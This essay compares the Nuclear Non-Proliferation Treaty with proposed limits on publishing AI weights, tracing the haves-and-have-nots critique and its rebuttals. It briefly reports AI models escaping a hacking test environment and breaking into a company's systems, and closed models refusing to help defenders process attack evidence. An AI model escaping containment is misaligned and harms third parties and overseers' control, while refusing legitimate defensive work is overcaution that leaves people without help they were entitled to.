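# The Non-Proliferation Treaty Comparison and the Charge That Limits on AI Weights Divide the World into Haves and Have-Nots

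## What the nuclear treaty says, and what a limit on publishing AI weights would do

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) allows five states to keep nuclear weapons, while all other members promise never to acquire them. In exchange, the other members receive help with peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment to negotiate on disarmament. The treaty came into force in March 1970. It has the widest membership of any arms control agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*.

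Some researchers and officials want an international limit on publishing the weights of powerful AI models, which are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine what a model does. Critics reply that such a limit would repeat the NPT's division of the world into haves and have-nots. They argue that a few states and companies would have the strongest models, and everyone else would use whatever those states and companies chose to sell, lend or release. How fair the charge is depends on what states agreed to in 1968 and on which AI rule people have in mind, since "an NPT for AI" can mean at least three different things.

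### The text of the treaty

The NPT's central definition is in Article IX. In the text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, a nuclear-weapon state is one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. A state that built its first bomb in 1974, or builds one next year, is legally a non-nuclear-weapon state, however many warheads it has. Changing the definition would take an amendment, which under Article VIII needs the votes of a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states. Each of the five can therefore block any change to its own status.

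Articles I and II set out the ban. Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to "assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear state to make them. The second promise covers only help to non-nuclear states, so the five nuclear-weapon states may help one another make weapons. Article I does not limit how many weapons they build for themselves. Under Article II, the non-nuclear states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek or accept help in making them.

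Article III requires each non-nuclear member to reach an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and to accept its safeguards on all fissionable material in all its peaceful activities. No clause requires the five nuclear-weapon states to admit inspectors. The article also bars every member from supplying fissionable material, or equipment specially made for processing it, to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards cover the material.

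The inspections were weaker in practice. Carl Robichaud (2023) explains in the magazine *Asterisk* that under a basic agreement, a state declares which materials and facilities it will submit to inspection. In the 1990s the IAEA discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme. The agency then drew up a stricter Additional Protocol, which by Robichaud's count applied in 140 states, all of which had accepted it voluntarily.

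The first thing the non-nuclear states get in return is Article IV, which recognises an "inalienable right" of all members to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination, as long as they respect Articles I and II. All members also undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those able to do so must cooperate in developing peaceful uses elsewhere, with regard for the needs of poorer regions. The article sets no quantities or deadlines and provides no procedure for a state that thinks it has received too little, and whether suppliers have honoured it has long been disputed. The right is broad, though. Robichaud points out that peaceful use may include a state's own enrichment and reprocessing plants, so a member can come very close to a bomb without breaking the treaty.

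Article V, which people seldom discuss, is relevant to AI. In the 1960s engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions for civil projects such as digging canals. The treaty's members agreed that non-nuclear states should enjoy the benefits of such explosions, at a charge as low as possible and with nothing added for research and development. Since Article I forbids the transfer of the devices themselves, nuclear states would keep the devices and carry out the explosions as a service.

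Article VI, the disarmament clause, obliges "each of the Parties", nuclear or not, to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general disarmament. It sets no date by which anyone must dismantle a weapon. Readers often take the article to be stronger than it is. The Arms Control Association, for instance, summarises the five nuclear-weapon states as committed to pursuing general and complete disarmament. How the five have behaved under the article is one of the main grievances against them.

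Article X lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other members and to the UN Security Council, with a statement of the events. The article also required a conference, twenty-five years after the treaty entered into force, to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. On 11 May 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. After that, the non-nuclear states had no scheduled date at which they could threaten to let the treaty lapse. They kept a right to periodic review conferences, one of which opened in New York in April 2026.

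### Who joined, who stayed out and who left

The five nuclear-weapon states are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. France and China declined to join at first, as did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, several of which had weapons programmes. Robichaud compares the treaty in those years to a white picket fence. Membership grew from 46 states to 91 by 1975, and The Conversation's *A new nuclear arms race is accelerating* (2026) reports 190 members in April 2026.

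France and China joined in 1992 and were allowed to keep their weapons because both had tested a bomb before 1967. India, Israel and Pakistan, all nuclear-armed, missed that date and have never joined. South Sudan has not joined either, but it is not believed to have ever sought a bomb. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear security, notes in its tutorial on the treaty that the three nuclear-armed countries could join only by eliminating their arsenals and accepting safeguards on all their nuclear material. South Africa did this, dismantling its six warheads and joining as a non-nuclear state in 1991. No other government that built its own bombs has done the same.

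North Korea is the only state to have left the treaty. It joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003, but Our World in Data's *Status of countries regarding the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* records that the remaining members still disagree about its status and that the UN disarmament office still lists its accession. This is why the treaty is sometimes counted as having 191 members.

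Iran may become the second state to leave the treaty. Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT* reports that the lawmakers invoked Article X, complained of "structural discrimination", and argued that Iran had accepted extensive monitoring without receiving the benefits of Article IV or any protection for its safeguarded sites from attack. Their account is hardly neutral, since Iran has a long record of disputes over its compliance and they were writing after two wars, but it is the original form of the haves-and-have-nots complaint, made about the nuclear treaty itself. The Iranian government has not acted on their call. Sputnik's *Iranian foreign ministry: Iran is still a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has not decided to withdraw* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state agency, says a foreign ministry spokesman told reporters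 on 23 November 2026 that Tehran had made no decision to leave.

### Weights, open release and served access

A current AI model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called the weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers to improve the model's outputs. Producing the final list accounts for nearly all the expense, and copying it costs almost nothing. At one byte per number, a model with a trillion weights fills about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Anyone with the file and a suitable machine can run the model or train it further to change its behaviour.

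Some developers publish their models' weights. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, describes these open-weight models as ones that anyone can download and modify, and adds that most of the capable ones are Chinese, among them GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Some open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device, but others require specialised hardware, so a poor country may have a large model's weights but lack the machines to run it.

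Other developers provide served access, keeping the weights on their own computers while customers send requests over the internet. The provider can watch for misuse, refuse requests, change the model or end the service, and so, in effect, can its government. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide. Such an order could not have cut off customers who already had the weights on their own machines.

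Nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights. A developer that regrets a release can delete its own file, but it cannot delete the copies others have made, or cut off the people using them by shutting down a server or closing accounts. If the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests, a user with the weights can train it to comply. The institute IISD notes in its summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models. The problem shrinks a little over time as newer models overtake the published one.

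Publishing weights differs from transferring a warhead in a way that affects any rule modelled on Article I. A state that gives away a warhead has one fewer and knows who received it, whereas a developer that publishes weights keeps its own copy and supplies every state, company and individual at once. A limit on weights could therefore work only if it applied before publication. The models that Hedlin lists would remain in circulation whatever governments agreed.

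### Three different rules

The simplest rule is an agreement between governments that nobody may publish the weights of a model above some level of capability or some amount of training computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Developers could still publish models below the threshold, and they could build models above it, keep them and sell access to them. This resembles Article I of the NPT without Article II, because holders would promise not to pass on the weights, but nobody would promise not to build such a model. A state with enough chips, money and engineers could train a strong model of its own without breaking the rule. Most states don't have enough of any of these, so the ban would close their only route to a strong model under their own control. The haves-and-have-nots charge is then mainly about dependence, and it becomes stronger if the threshold stays fixed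 while the holders' models improve.

Some proposals replace the fixed line with a judgement about each model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight advanced AI, recommends that developers open models only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be effectively mitigated. It assigns the evaluation to AI safety institutes, outside experts and international oversight bodies. Such a test is easier to change as safeguards improve than a number in a treaty. But a state that suspects the holders of protecting their lead will want to know who sits on those bodies, and a flexible standard leaves more room for favouritism.

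A licence system goes further, because it restricts building and holding models as well as publishing them. A government or an international authority would approve certain developers to train models above the threshold, and everyone else would have to stay below it. This restriction is a counterpart to Article II, and it gives the charge its strongest form, since a country without an approved developer could not lawfully catch up even if it found the means. Much depends on who can get a licence. If licences go to any developer that meets published safety standards, newcomers can in principle qualify, whereas the NPT admits no new nuclear-weapon states, though the cost of meeting the standards may keep most newcomers out anyway. If licences go to the companies that already lead, they exclude newcomers just as the NPT's 1967 date does.

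Enforcement would probably rest on computing power. Robichaud wrote in 2023 that it was the likely choke point, as enriched uranium and plutonium are for bombs, because observers can find large server clusters. He also warned that observers would struggle to tell what the machines were doing. The order that Anthropic received in June was also a licence requirement, but it was narrower because it covered only foreigners' access to two finished models. The company could still build its next model.

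A common cap differs from both because it stops holders and non-holders alike from building anything stronger than an agreed level. The closest NPT provision is Article VI, which requires members to negotiate an end to the arms race. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in California, has drafted an international agreement of this type. OpenAI proposed a looser version on 30 November 2026, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities and asked other leading developers to make the same commitment. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The company suggested measuring this partly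 with perplexity, which scores how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. The limits could rise as safeguards improve. OpenAI said that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards.

The charge is much weaker against a cap of this sort, because the prohibition is the same for everyone and those behind may advance to the agreed level while those at the top wait. But holders would still start with their lead unless they also deleted or opened up what they already have, and in OpenAI's version the leading companies would presumably have the most say over when the limit moves.

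People confuse these rules partly because they often support more than one of them, but each can exist alone. Governments could forbid publishing weights without doing anything to slow the leading laboratories, or slow the laboratories without forbidding publication. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that stopping frontier development does not require banning open-weight models, since current ones are far behind the laboratories' internal systems and nobody can use them for runaway self-improvement without enormous computing power. The writer works for a company that serves open-weight models and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the rules are separable even if those technical claims are wrong. The NPT comparison therefore depends on whether a proposal also limits what the holders themselves build. If it does not, it has no counterpart to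 Article VI.

### What is in force, article by article

As of the end of November 2026, no binding international limit on publishing AI weights is in force. Existing measures are either national, such as the American export directive, or voluntary. OpenAI addressed its proposal to other companies. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which danielms favours, is a bill before the US Congress. IISD reports that a few regulatory regimes are beginning to make some risk-management practices legal requirements, but this falls far short of a treaty on weights.

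Talks between governments have covered subjects other than limits on publishing AI weights, or have stayed informal. According to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, discussion widened in 2025, when the UN secretary-general issued a first report on military AI and the General Assembly decided to hold informal exchanges in 2026. In a speech reported in Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*, the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and said that developing countries have had little influence over technologies that will shape their economies. In November, Lopez Conte (2026), in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, an analysis for the UN's disarmament research institute, found that policy responses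 had not kept pace with the spread of open models among malicious groups. That month, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, were still asking what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

The table therefore compares a treaty in force with a set of proposals and commercial practices.

| NPT article | What states agreed | Nearest AI counterpart | Does it exist? |
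|---|---|---|---|
| IX (definition) | A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a device before 1 January 1967 | A capability or FLOP threshold, or a list of licence holders | No |
| I | Holders transfer no weapons and give non-nuclear states no help in making them | A ban on publishing or handing over weights above a threshold | Proposals only |
| II | Non-nuclear states neither make nor acquire weapons | A licence requirement for building strong models; a publication ban alone contains nothing similar | No international rule |
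| III | Non-nuclear states accept IAEA safeguards | Inspection of large computing clusters and training runs | No |
| IV | All members may use peaceful nuclear technology and share in its exchange | Served access, and open models below the threshold | Yes, as products; no treaty gives a state a right to them |
| V | Holders provide peaceful explosions as a cheap service | Served access at a price that leaves out development costs | No |
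| VI | All members negotiate on ending the arms race and on disarmament | A common cap on building stronger models | Proposals only |
| X | A member may leave on three months' notice | Withdrawal from a limit on weights | No; and weights that a departing state published would stay public even if it later rejoined |

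## The charge: a limit on weights would fix who holds the strongest AI

Complaints that the NPT divides the world into two classes began while governments were still negotiating it. India called for a non-discriminatory treaty in 1965 and declined to sign the final one in 1968. In December 1970, João Augusto de Araújo Castro, Brazil's ambassador to the UN and a former foreign minister, told an audience in Washington that the United States and the Soviet Union were jointly freezing world power where it stood. *El Continente Americano dentro de la Problemática Mundial*, the Spanish version of that lecture, ties the freeze to two dates that he called arbitrary. The UN Charter took effect on 24 October 1945, with five permanent seats on the Security Council, and 1 January 1967 was the date before which a country had to have tested a bomb to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. He returned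 to the subject in *The United Nations and the Freezing of the International Power Structure* (1972), an article in the journal *International Organization* that grew out of a speech to Brazil's National War College.

He also objected that the treaty treated strong countries as adult and responsible, and weak ones as neither. This assumed that power makes countries prudent, and he thought all of history showed otherwise. He pointed out that the treaty required little of the nuclear states. They promised not to pass on weapons technology, which no member of what he called the Atomic Club was eager to do anyway, and he dismissed Article VI as innocuous. Even France and China, which had refused to sign, stood to gain, because the treaty kept West Germany and Japan from becoming nuclear rivals in their regions.

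Araújo Castro saw the same pattern outside the military field. The Charter had given five countries privileges over peace and security, and the NPT extended such privileges to science and technology. Rich countries were also starting to warn poor ones about population growth and industrial pollution. He granted that pollution was serious, but remarked that most of the planet had not yet had the opportunity to be polluted, and that stabilising many countries at their current economic level would keep them at a very low one. This part of his argument applies most easily to AI, since many warnings about open models come from companies that already have strong models.

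The idea persisted after the Cold War. The Brazilian scholar Ismara Izepe de Souza finds that Presidents Lula and Rousseff referred several times to the "freezing of world power" when they called for changes to international institutions. Brazil had joined the NPT in 1998, so it was now making the complaint as a member.

Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, used a similar complaint to defend building the bomb. A few months after India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998, he asked in his *Foreign Affairs* essay *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998) why India's weapons should be dangerous if the five powers' weapons made the world safer. He gave special weight to the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995. India had shown with its 1974 test that it could build a bomb, and he wrote that it could have gone on without openly arming itself if the world had not formally legitimised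 nuclear weapons.

Singh's famous phrase, "a sort of international nuclear apartheid", refers to a narrower divide than the one between the treaty's two classes of member. It separates countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector from the rest. Singh observed that most countries without nuclear weapons have the protection of a country that has them. He counted Europe, the Americas, Japan, South Korea and Australasia under one nuclear umbrella or another, which left Africa and southern Asia outside. He proposed that the world adopt either universal disarmament or equal security for all.

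The phrase "nuclear apartheid" was already in use. In February 1998, the Christian Science Monitor's *Dispel South Asia's Nuclear Cloud* applied it to American sanctions on Pakistan. Not everyone in the region accepted Singh's account of the tests. A critic in Himal Southasian replied that India had been more secure before May 1998 than a decade earlier, and that a principled fight against nuclear apartheid had nothing to do with the decision. If the critic is right, India's motives are discredited, but the treaty could still be unfair. A more serious weakness, it seems to me, is that India's tests moved one country to the favoured side and did nothing for the countries still on the other.

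### The premises of the AI version

The case against a limit on weights runs along similar lines. Different critics supply different parts of it, and few of them had an actual treaty in mind, but together the parts make this argument:

1. The rule forbids publishing the weights of strong models and leaves possession of them alone.
2. The states and companies that hold such models when the rule begins keep them and go on improving them.
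3. Most other countries can get a comparable model under their own control only if somebody publishes one.
4. Holding the weights gives power over those who depend on served access.
5. A division fixed by a date or a licence is unjust unless it is temporary or the favoured side compensates the rest.

If all five hold, a limit on weights would unjustly fix who holds the strongest AI.

Whether a rule leaves possession alone depends on the proposal, and the argument does not apply to a cap that applies equally to everyone. Araújo Castro's remark about costs does apply to a plain ban on publishing weights, with a difference. A company that sells access to its models would lose nothing and would no longer face free competitors, but developers that publish strong models would have to stop. Users of open-weight models would also lose a supply they already have, whereas the NPT did not cut off an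 existing supply of free warheads. On this point the complaint is stronger for AI than it was for nuclear weapons.

The premise that holders will keep improving their models could prove false if they agreed to slow down. If they don't, their lead may grow faster than it has so far. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) describes a July letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees of the leading AI companies organised and more than 1,300 people signed. The signatories warned that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to slow development. If they are right about automation and nobody slows down, a country that was a year behind when a publication ban began could soon be much further behind.

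The claim that other countries depend on published weights has good support, some of it from rich countries. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Rakuten AI 3.0, which launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model and had some government funding, turned out to be built on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. Abeja's Japanese model, also government-funded, and Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, are both built on Alibaba's Qwen. These cases show only that building on published weights is cheaper than starting from nothing. Japan could probably train a strong model of its own if it had to, but most countries could not, and the price is rising. The research group Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the largest training runs would cost over a billion dollars by 2027.

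A country can also get a strong model by buying chips and training one, or by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some of those who worry about open weights want to restrict these routes too. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on 27 July 2026 for stricter limits on chip exports, measures to stop companies from distilling rivals' models on a large scale, and safety tests for every model above some level of capability, whether or not its weights are public. He did not call for a ban on open weights. He said that Anthropic had never advocated one, and he described open models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". But a government that added a publication ban to his first two measures would be restricting all three routes at once, and a non-holder would judge the ban together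 with those measures.

A US rule of January 2025 gave a list of favoured countries easier access to AI weights. It required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP but exempted 18 allies, none of them African. An African researcher's essay on AI safety research in Africa for Brookings, an American think tank, predicted that African governments would struggle with the licence conditions, in part because the rule favoured partners with supply chains independent of China, Africa's leading supplier of AI technology. The rule did not cover published weights, and the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

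The same author doubts that publication frees anyone. Developers alone decide what to release and can reverse their decisions, as OpenAI and the French company Mistral did when they became less open, so African researchers who rely on open models still depend on the developers. They also lack hardware. In a survey of data scientists on the African platform Zindi, 1 percent had their own graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, and 4 percent paid for cloud access, mostly enough for about two hours a day on an old chip. The other 95 percent used ordinary laptops or free online tools. In Kenya, an Nvidia A100 graphics processor cost 75 percent of GDP per capita. A publication ban would take less from these users than the premise implies, but they would still lose something, because any hosting company can sell access to a published model, which keeps prices down and gives customers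 alternatives.

How much power a holder has over its customers is harder to judge. Hindustan Times' *The true meaning of sovereign AI power* (2026) states the premise: "Building the strongest systems confers power." The American order in June that led Anthropic to switch off two models shows that a government can use this power. An incident the following month shows that a customer can also be harmed unintentionally. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. ComplexDiscovery reports that Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack because the leading closed American models could not tell a defender from an attacker and refused to process the evidence.

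Dependence on foreign suppliers is ordinary, however, and countries do not usually call it apartheid. Most buy their airliners from two manufacturers, for example. How much the dependence matters depends largely on the number of suppliers. At present, several companies in two rival countries sell access to strong models, so a customer that loses one supplier can often turn to another. The holders would have the most power if they acted together, which is a reason to scrutinize any agreement that only holders negotiate.

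The premise about justice is the only one that facts cannot settle. Many unequal rules are fair. Pharmacists may keep drugs that their customers may not, and few people object, because anyone can train as a pharmacist and the rule protects the customers. The NPT gives other countries no way to qualify as nuclear-weapon states. A publication ban need not mention a date, but whoever had a strong model when it began would have much the same advantage as a country that had tested a bomb before 1967. The exceptions in the premise come from the nuclear bargain, which offered non-nuclear states peaceful technology as compensation and which they could at first regard as temporary.

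A defender of limits can accept every factual premise of the charge and answer that protection from a catastrophe is compensation enough. Araújo Castro met arguments of this kind in debates about population and the environment. He did not deny that countries would have to give up some sovereignty for the common good, but he wanted them to become equals in fact first and then make the necessary concessions as equals. On that view, a limit that non-holders had helped to write would be easier to justify than an identical one that the holders drafted and offered for signature.

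### Who draws the nuclear parallel

Some of the most explicit comparisons come from India and Pakistan, which stayed out of the NPT and faced sanctions and lost trade as a result. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*, asks in its standfirst whether the Global South will own AI "or merely rent it". It begins with President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace speech, which offered to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries. The writer calls the offer a system for deciding who was permitted to know, and says decades of American sanctions taught Pakistan that such expertise "was leased, with the lessor retaining the right of eviction". Washington now offers countries American chips and models under American export rules and describes the result as sovereignty. The writer considers this a contradiction, because sovereignty that is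 given to a country can also be taken away.

It targets chips, export terms and licensed access, so it supports the premise about power but is less relevant to publishing weights. The nuclear history can also be read another way. Pakistan did build the bomb, and Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran its uranium enrichment programme, sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A supplier could see Pakistan as the best argument for keeping the right of eviction.

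In The Indian Express' *Bhabha, Cold War, nuclear technology, 1955*, the Indian foreign policy analyst C. Raja Mohan argues that only countries with their own capacity get to shape international rules, so India should build AI at home and work with the United States instead of relying on "moral exhortation". He draws this lesson from India's nuclear history. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha presided over the first UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy and argued that developing countries should have access to the technology. India's influence faded after Bhabha and Prime Minister Nehru died in the mid-1960s, and by the mid-1970s the country was isolated in nuclear matters. China and South Korea began their civilian programmes much later and now dominate reactor exports to the Global South.

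He wrote this during the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where Prime Minister Narendra Modi made a different nuclear comparison. Oman Observer's *At AI Summit, India tries to find a way* (2026), a reprint from *The New York Times*, reports that Modi likened AI to nuclear power because both can destroy and serve good ends, and said that AI without direction would lead to destruction. This is closer to an argument for control than to the haves-and-have-nots complaint, with which it is sometimes grouped. At the end of that week, India became the tenth member of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to protect the supply chains for AI and advanced chips. Like Singh in 1998, Modi's government presented itself as the voice of the excluded while working to join the insiders.

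In *Open-source AI and the Choice Before Us*, which he based on a June 2026 speech, United Nations University rector Tshilidzi Marwala makes much of the same charge without comparing AI to nuclear weapons. He repeats António Guterres's warning about a world of AI haves and have-nots, and adds a division between countries that develop AI and countries that only use it. He argues that countries that only use AI risk depending on other people's technical decisions, and that open-source AI is one of the few ways to lower the cost of becoming a developer. He does not oppose limits, however. He accepts that people can misuse a model that anyone can improve, and wants openness and governance to develop together. Both critics and defenders of limits can therefore cite him fairly.

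### The July 2026 letter

The most prominent defence of open weights came from American business. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a three-page letter to US policymakers. By early August it had more than 270 signatories. OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed later, but Anthropic has not.

The signatories say that open weights let small firms, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without paying the top price for every task. They also say that customers can avoid depending on one provider, and that competition keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They concede that developers lose control of the weights they publish, but think prohibition is the wrong response because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and a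 few closed models would be single points of failure. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

The letter contains no nuclear comparison, and its concern with concentration is mostly domestic. The have-nots it describes are American factories, hospitals and start-ups. Its signatories want open weights to "extend American technological leadership", which is close to the opposite of what the Pakistani essayist wants. Pakistan's government would get free models under this arrangement because American companies thought they served American interests.

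Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, makes an argument closer to the international version of the charge. Il Foglio's *Zuckerberg vs Amodei* (2026) reports his view that a state's technological sovereignty depends on being able to run models on its own hardware. The newspaper also notes that Nvidia sells that hardware, so its market grows with every downloaded copy of a model, and that it has committed $26 billion to building open models. Other signatories also have stakes: Meta and Mistral publish weights, and the venture capital firms on the list fund start-ups that cannot afford the best closed models. These interests don't make the argument wrong, and some signatories, such as OpenAI, earn their money mainly by selling access to models they host. But signing required little of them, since the letter changed no law and committed nobody to publishing anything.

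### Companies on the favoured side

Araújo Castro and Singh were writing about governments. According to Minval's Russian-language summary of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, governments built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, while AI is built mainly by private companies. A limit on weights would therefore favour certain companies as well as certain states.

A limit on weights would divide countries differently than the NPT did. The United States and China have the leading developers, while Britain, France and Russia, which the NPT placed among the haves, would mostly be customers. France's Mistral trails the leaders, and London-based Google DeepMind belongs to an American company. People and businesses inside the United States and China would also be excluded, so an American dissident would gain nothing from the strongest models being American. The Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight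 AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* presents open-weight models as political activists' only means of fighting authoritarian governments, and accuses the top AI companies of trying to stop them.

Unlike the nuclear states, a company wants customers, so it has a reason to sell access widely, and poor countries are less likely to be excluded completely than they were with warheads. But a company also wants high prices and no free rivals, and a treaty that forbade publishing weights would protect it from competitors who give their models away. Non-holders would pay for that protection through higher prices. They would also depend on both a government, which can order the company to cut off foreigners, and the company, which can for its own reasons change its terms, its prices or the requests it refuses. A state with a grievance against the nuclear powers can raise it at a review conference,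 where they have to hear it, but a company would not be a party to a treaty on weights and would have no such obligation.

Companies may also help to write the rules. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has used the phrase "regulatory capture" about a voluntary scheme for testing models before release, meaning that firms bend regulation to their own advantage. He warned of AI concentrated in the hands of a few groups. Il Foglio points out that Meta had just released a closed model, Muse Spark, citing security as the reason.

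That example supports the argument of the critics at Truthout, who distrust both sides of the American debate. They expect the July letter and *Pacing the Frontier* to lead to the same two-tier arrangement, in which customisable models spread through the economy while a few companies own the most powerful systems and the infrastructure they run on, and help decide which dangers count. If the critics are right, a limit on weights would formalise an existing division. Leaving publication free would not end that division, because companies would still choose which of their models to publish.

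## The defence: why some accept an unequal rule and others propose an equal one

Some defenders of limits admit that a limit would be unequal but argue that the countries it excludes would still be better off. Others want to make the holders stop building stronger models too, so that the rule is the same for everyone.

### The case for accepting inequality

The political scientist Joseph Nye defended the NPT's unequal terms in a 1985 essay for *Foreign Policy*, "NPT: The Logic of Inequality". He had been a deputy undersecretary of state, and in an earlier article, "Maintaining a nonproliferation regime", he warned readers that he was responsible for much of the American policy he was assessing. He still held this view decades later, writing that all countries gain more in the long run from a strong non-proliferation regime than from arsenals of their own (Nye 2022).

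Russia's invasion of Ukraine had just made that harder to argue. Ukraine had inherited part of the Soviet arsenal in 1991 and agreed in 1994 to return the weapons to Russia in exchange for assurances about its borders from Russia, Britain and the United States. Russia broke its promise in 2014 and again, on a far larger scale, in 2022. Nye thought it too simple to conclude that the warheads would have kept Ukraine safe.

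The reasoning works best for two neighbours that both lack the bomb. Each might feel safer if it alone had one. But if one builds a bomb, the other will probably follow, and both will have paid for a weapons programme and will live with the risk of nuclear war. Both do better if neither builds, as long as each can trust the other. Asterisk describes how treaties supplied some of that trust. By ratifying the NPT and joining a nuclear-weapon-free zone, a country could show its neighbours that it was not seeking a bomb. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which created the first such zone. Brazil gains from Argentina's restraint however many warheads the United States has, so a country can resent the NPT's unfairness and still want the treaty to survive.

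The same reasoning applies to AI weights, up to a point. A country without a strong model may still prefer that its neighbour's army, local criminals and terrorist groups cannot download one. Weak states have the most to fear, because they have the fewest specialists to protect their hospitals, banks and power grids. But a country too poor to build nuclear weapons would have gained none from their spread, whereas publishing weights gives the model to poor countries as well as their enemies. Whether a poor country is safer as a result depends on what the model can do. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, but one that helps someone make a pathogen does much less for the victims, even if they have a copy.

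The argument also depends on four conditions. The neighbours must go without, so somebody has to check that they do. The holders must not use their advantage against countries that gave up the same capability, as Russia did against Ukraine. Non-holders must still get the ordinary benefits of the technology, which is the purpose of the trades some people propose. The realistic alternative to the unequal rule must be that many countries have the dangerous capability. If the holders could give it up as well, everyone else would be safer and equal, and the argument would no longer justify the holders' position.

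Defenders often add that nearly all countries joined the NPT by choice. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa are better examples of this than France, since they stayed out for decades and then joined as non-nuclear-weapon states. France also refused at first. Dombey, in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, quotes a note from the French embassy in Washington complaining that the draft "sanctions the supremacy of some countries over the rest". But France's later decision to join is weak evidence that countries accept unequal terms, because it joined as one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

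But the superpowers also influenced their choices. After India's 1974 test, the United States renewed its security guarantees to allies that went without the bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within the Warsaw Pact. Some scholars see the treaty mainly as collusion between the two superpowers. In *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, a 2021 article for the Washington think tank CSIS, Danny Bressler finds a formal version of that theory convincing for the Cold War but doubts that it is the whole story. The Soviet Union no longer existed when the members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, and hardly any have left since.

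### Did the treaty slow the spread?

If the NPT did little to limit the number of nuclear states, the non-nuclear states accepted their unequal position for nothing. The usual evidence that the treaty worked is how wrong the early forecasts were. In 1960, when three countries had the bomb, the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country able to build one had yet resisted the temptation. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. He was drawing on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which Asterisk recounts. McNamara thought eight more countries might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel.

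By 1973 only China and Israel had built a bomb. India and South Africa did so later, and the other four countries never did. The CIA was no more accurate after India's test, when it listed ten countries with the potential and the incentive to go nuclear. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built a bomb since then. The number of nuclear-armed countries has risen from four at the time of Kennedy's warning to nine today.

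The forecasts may have failed for reasons unrelated to the treaty. They treated the ability to build a bomb as a decision to build one. According to Asterisk, most governments weighed the costs and benefits and decided against it. Richard Betts, a critic cited by CSIS, argues that the treaty is an effect of non-proliferation and not a cause, because the countries that joined had little intention of building a bomb anyway. If he is right, the treaty only separates countries that want the bomb from those that do not.

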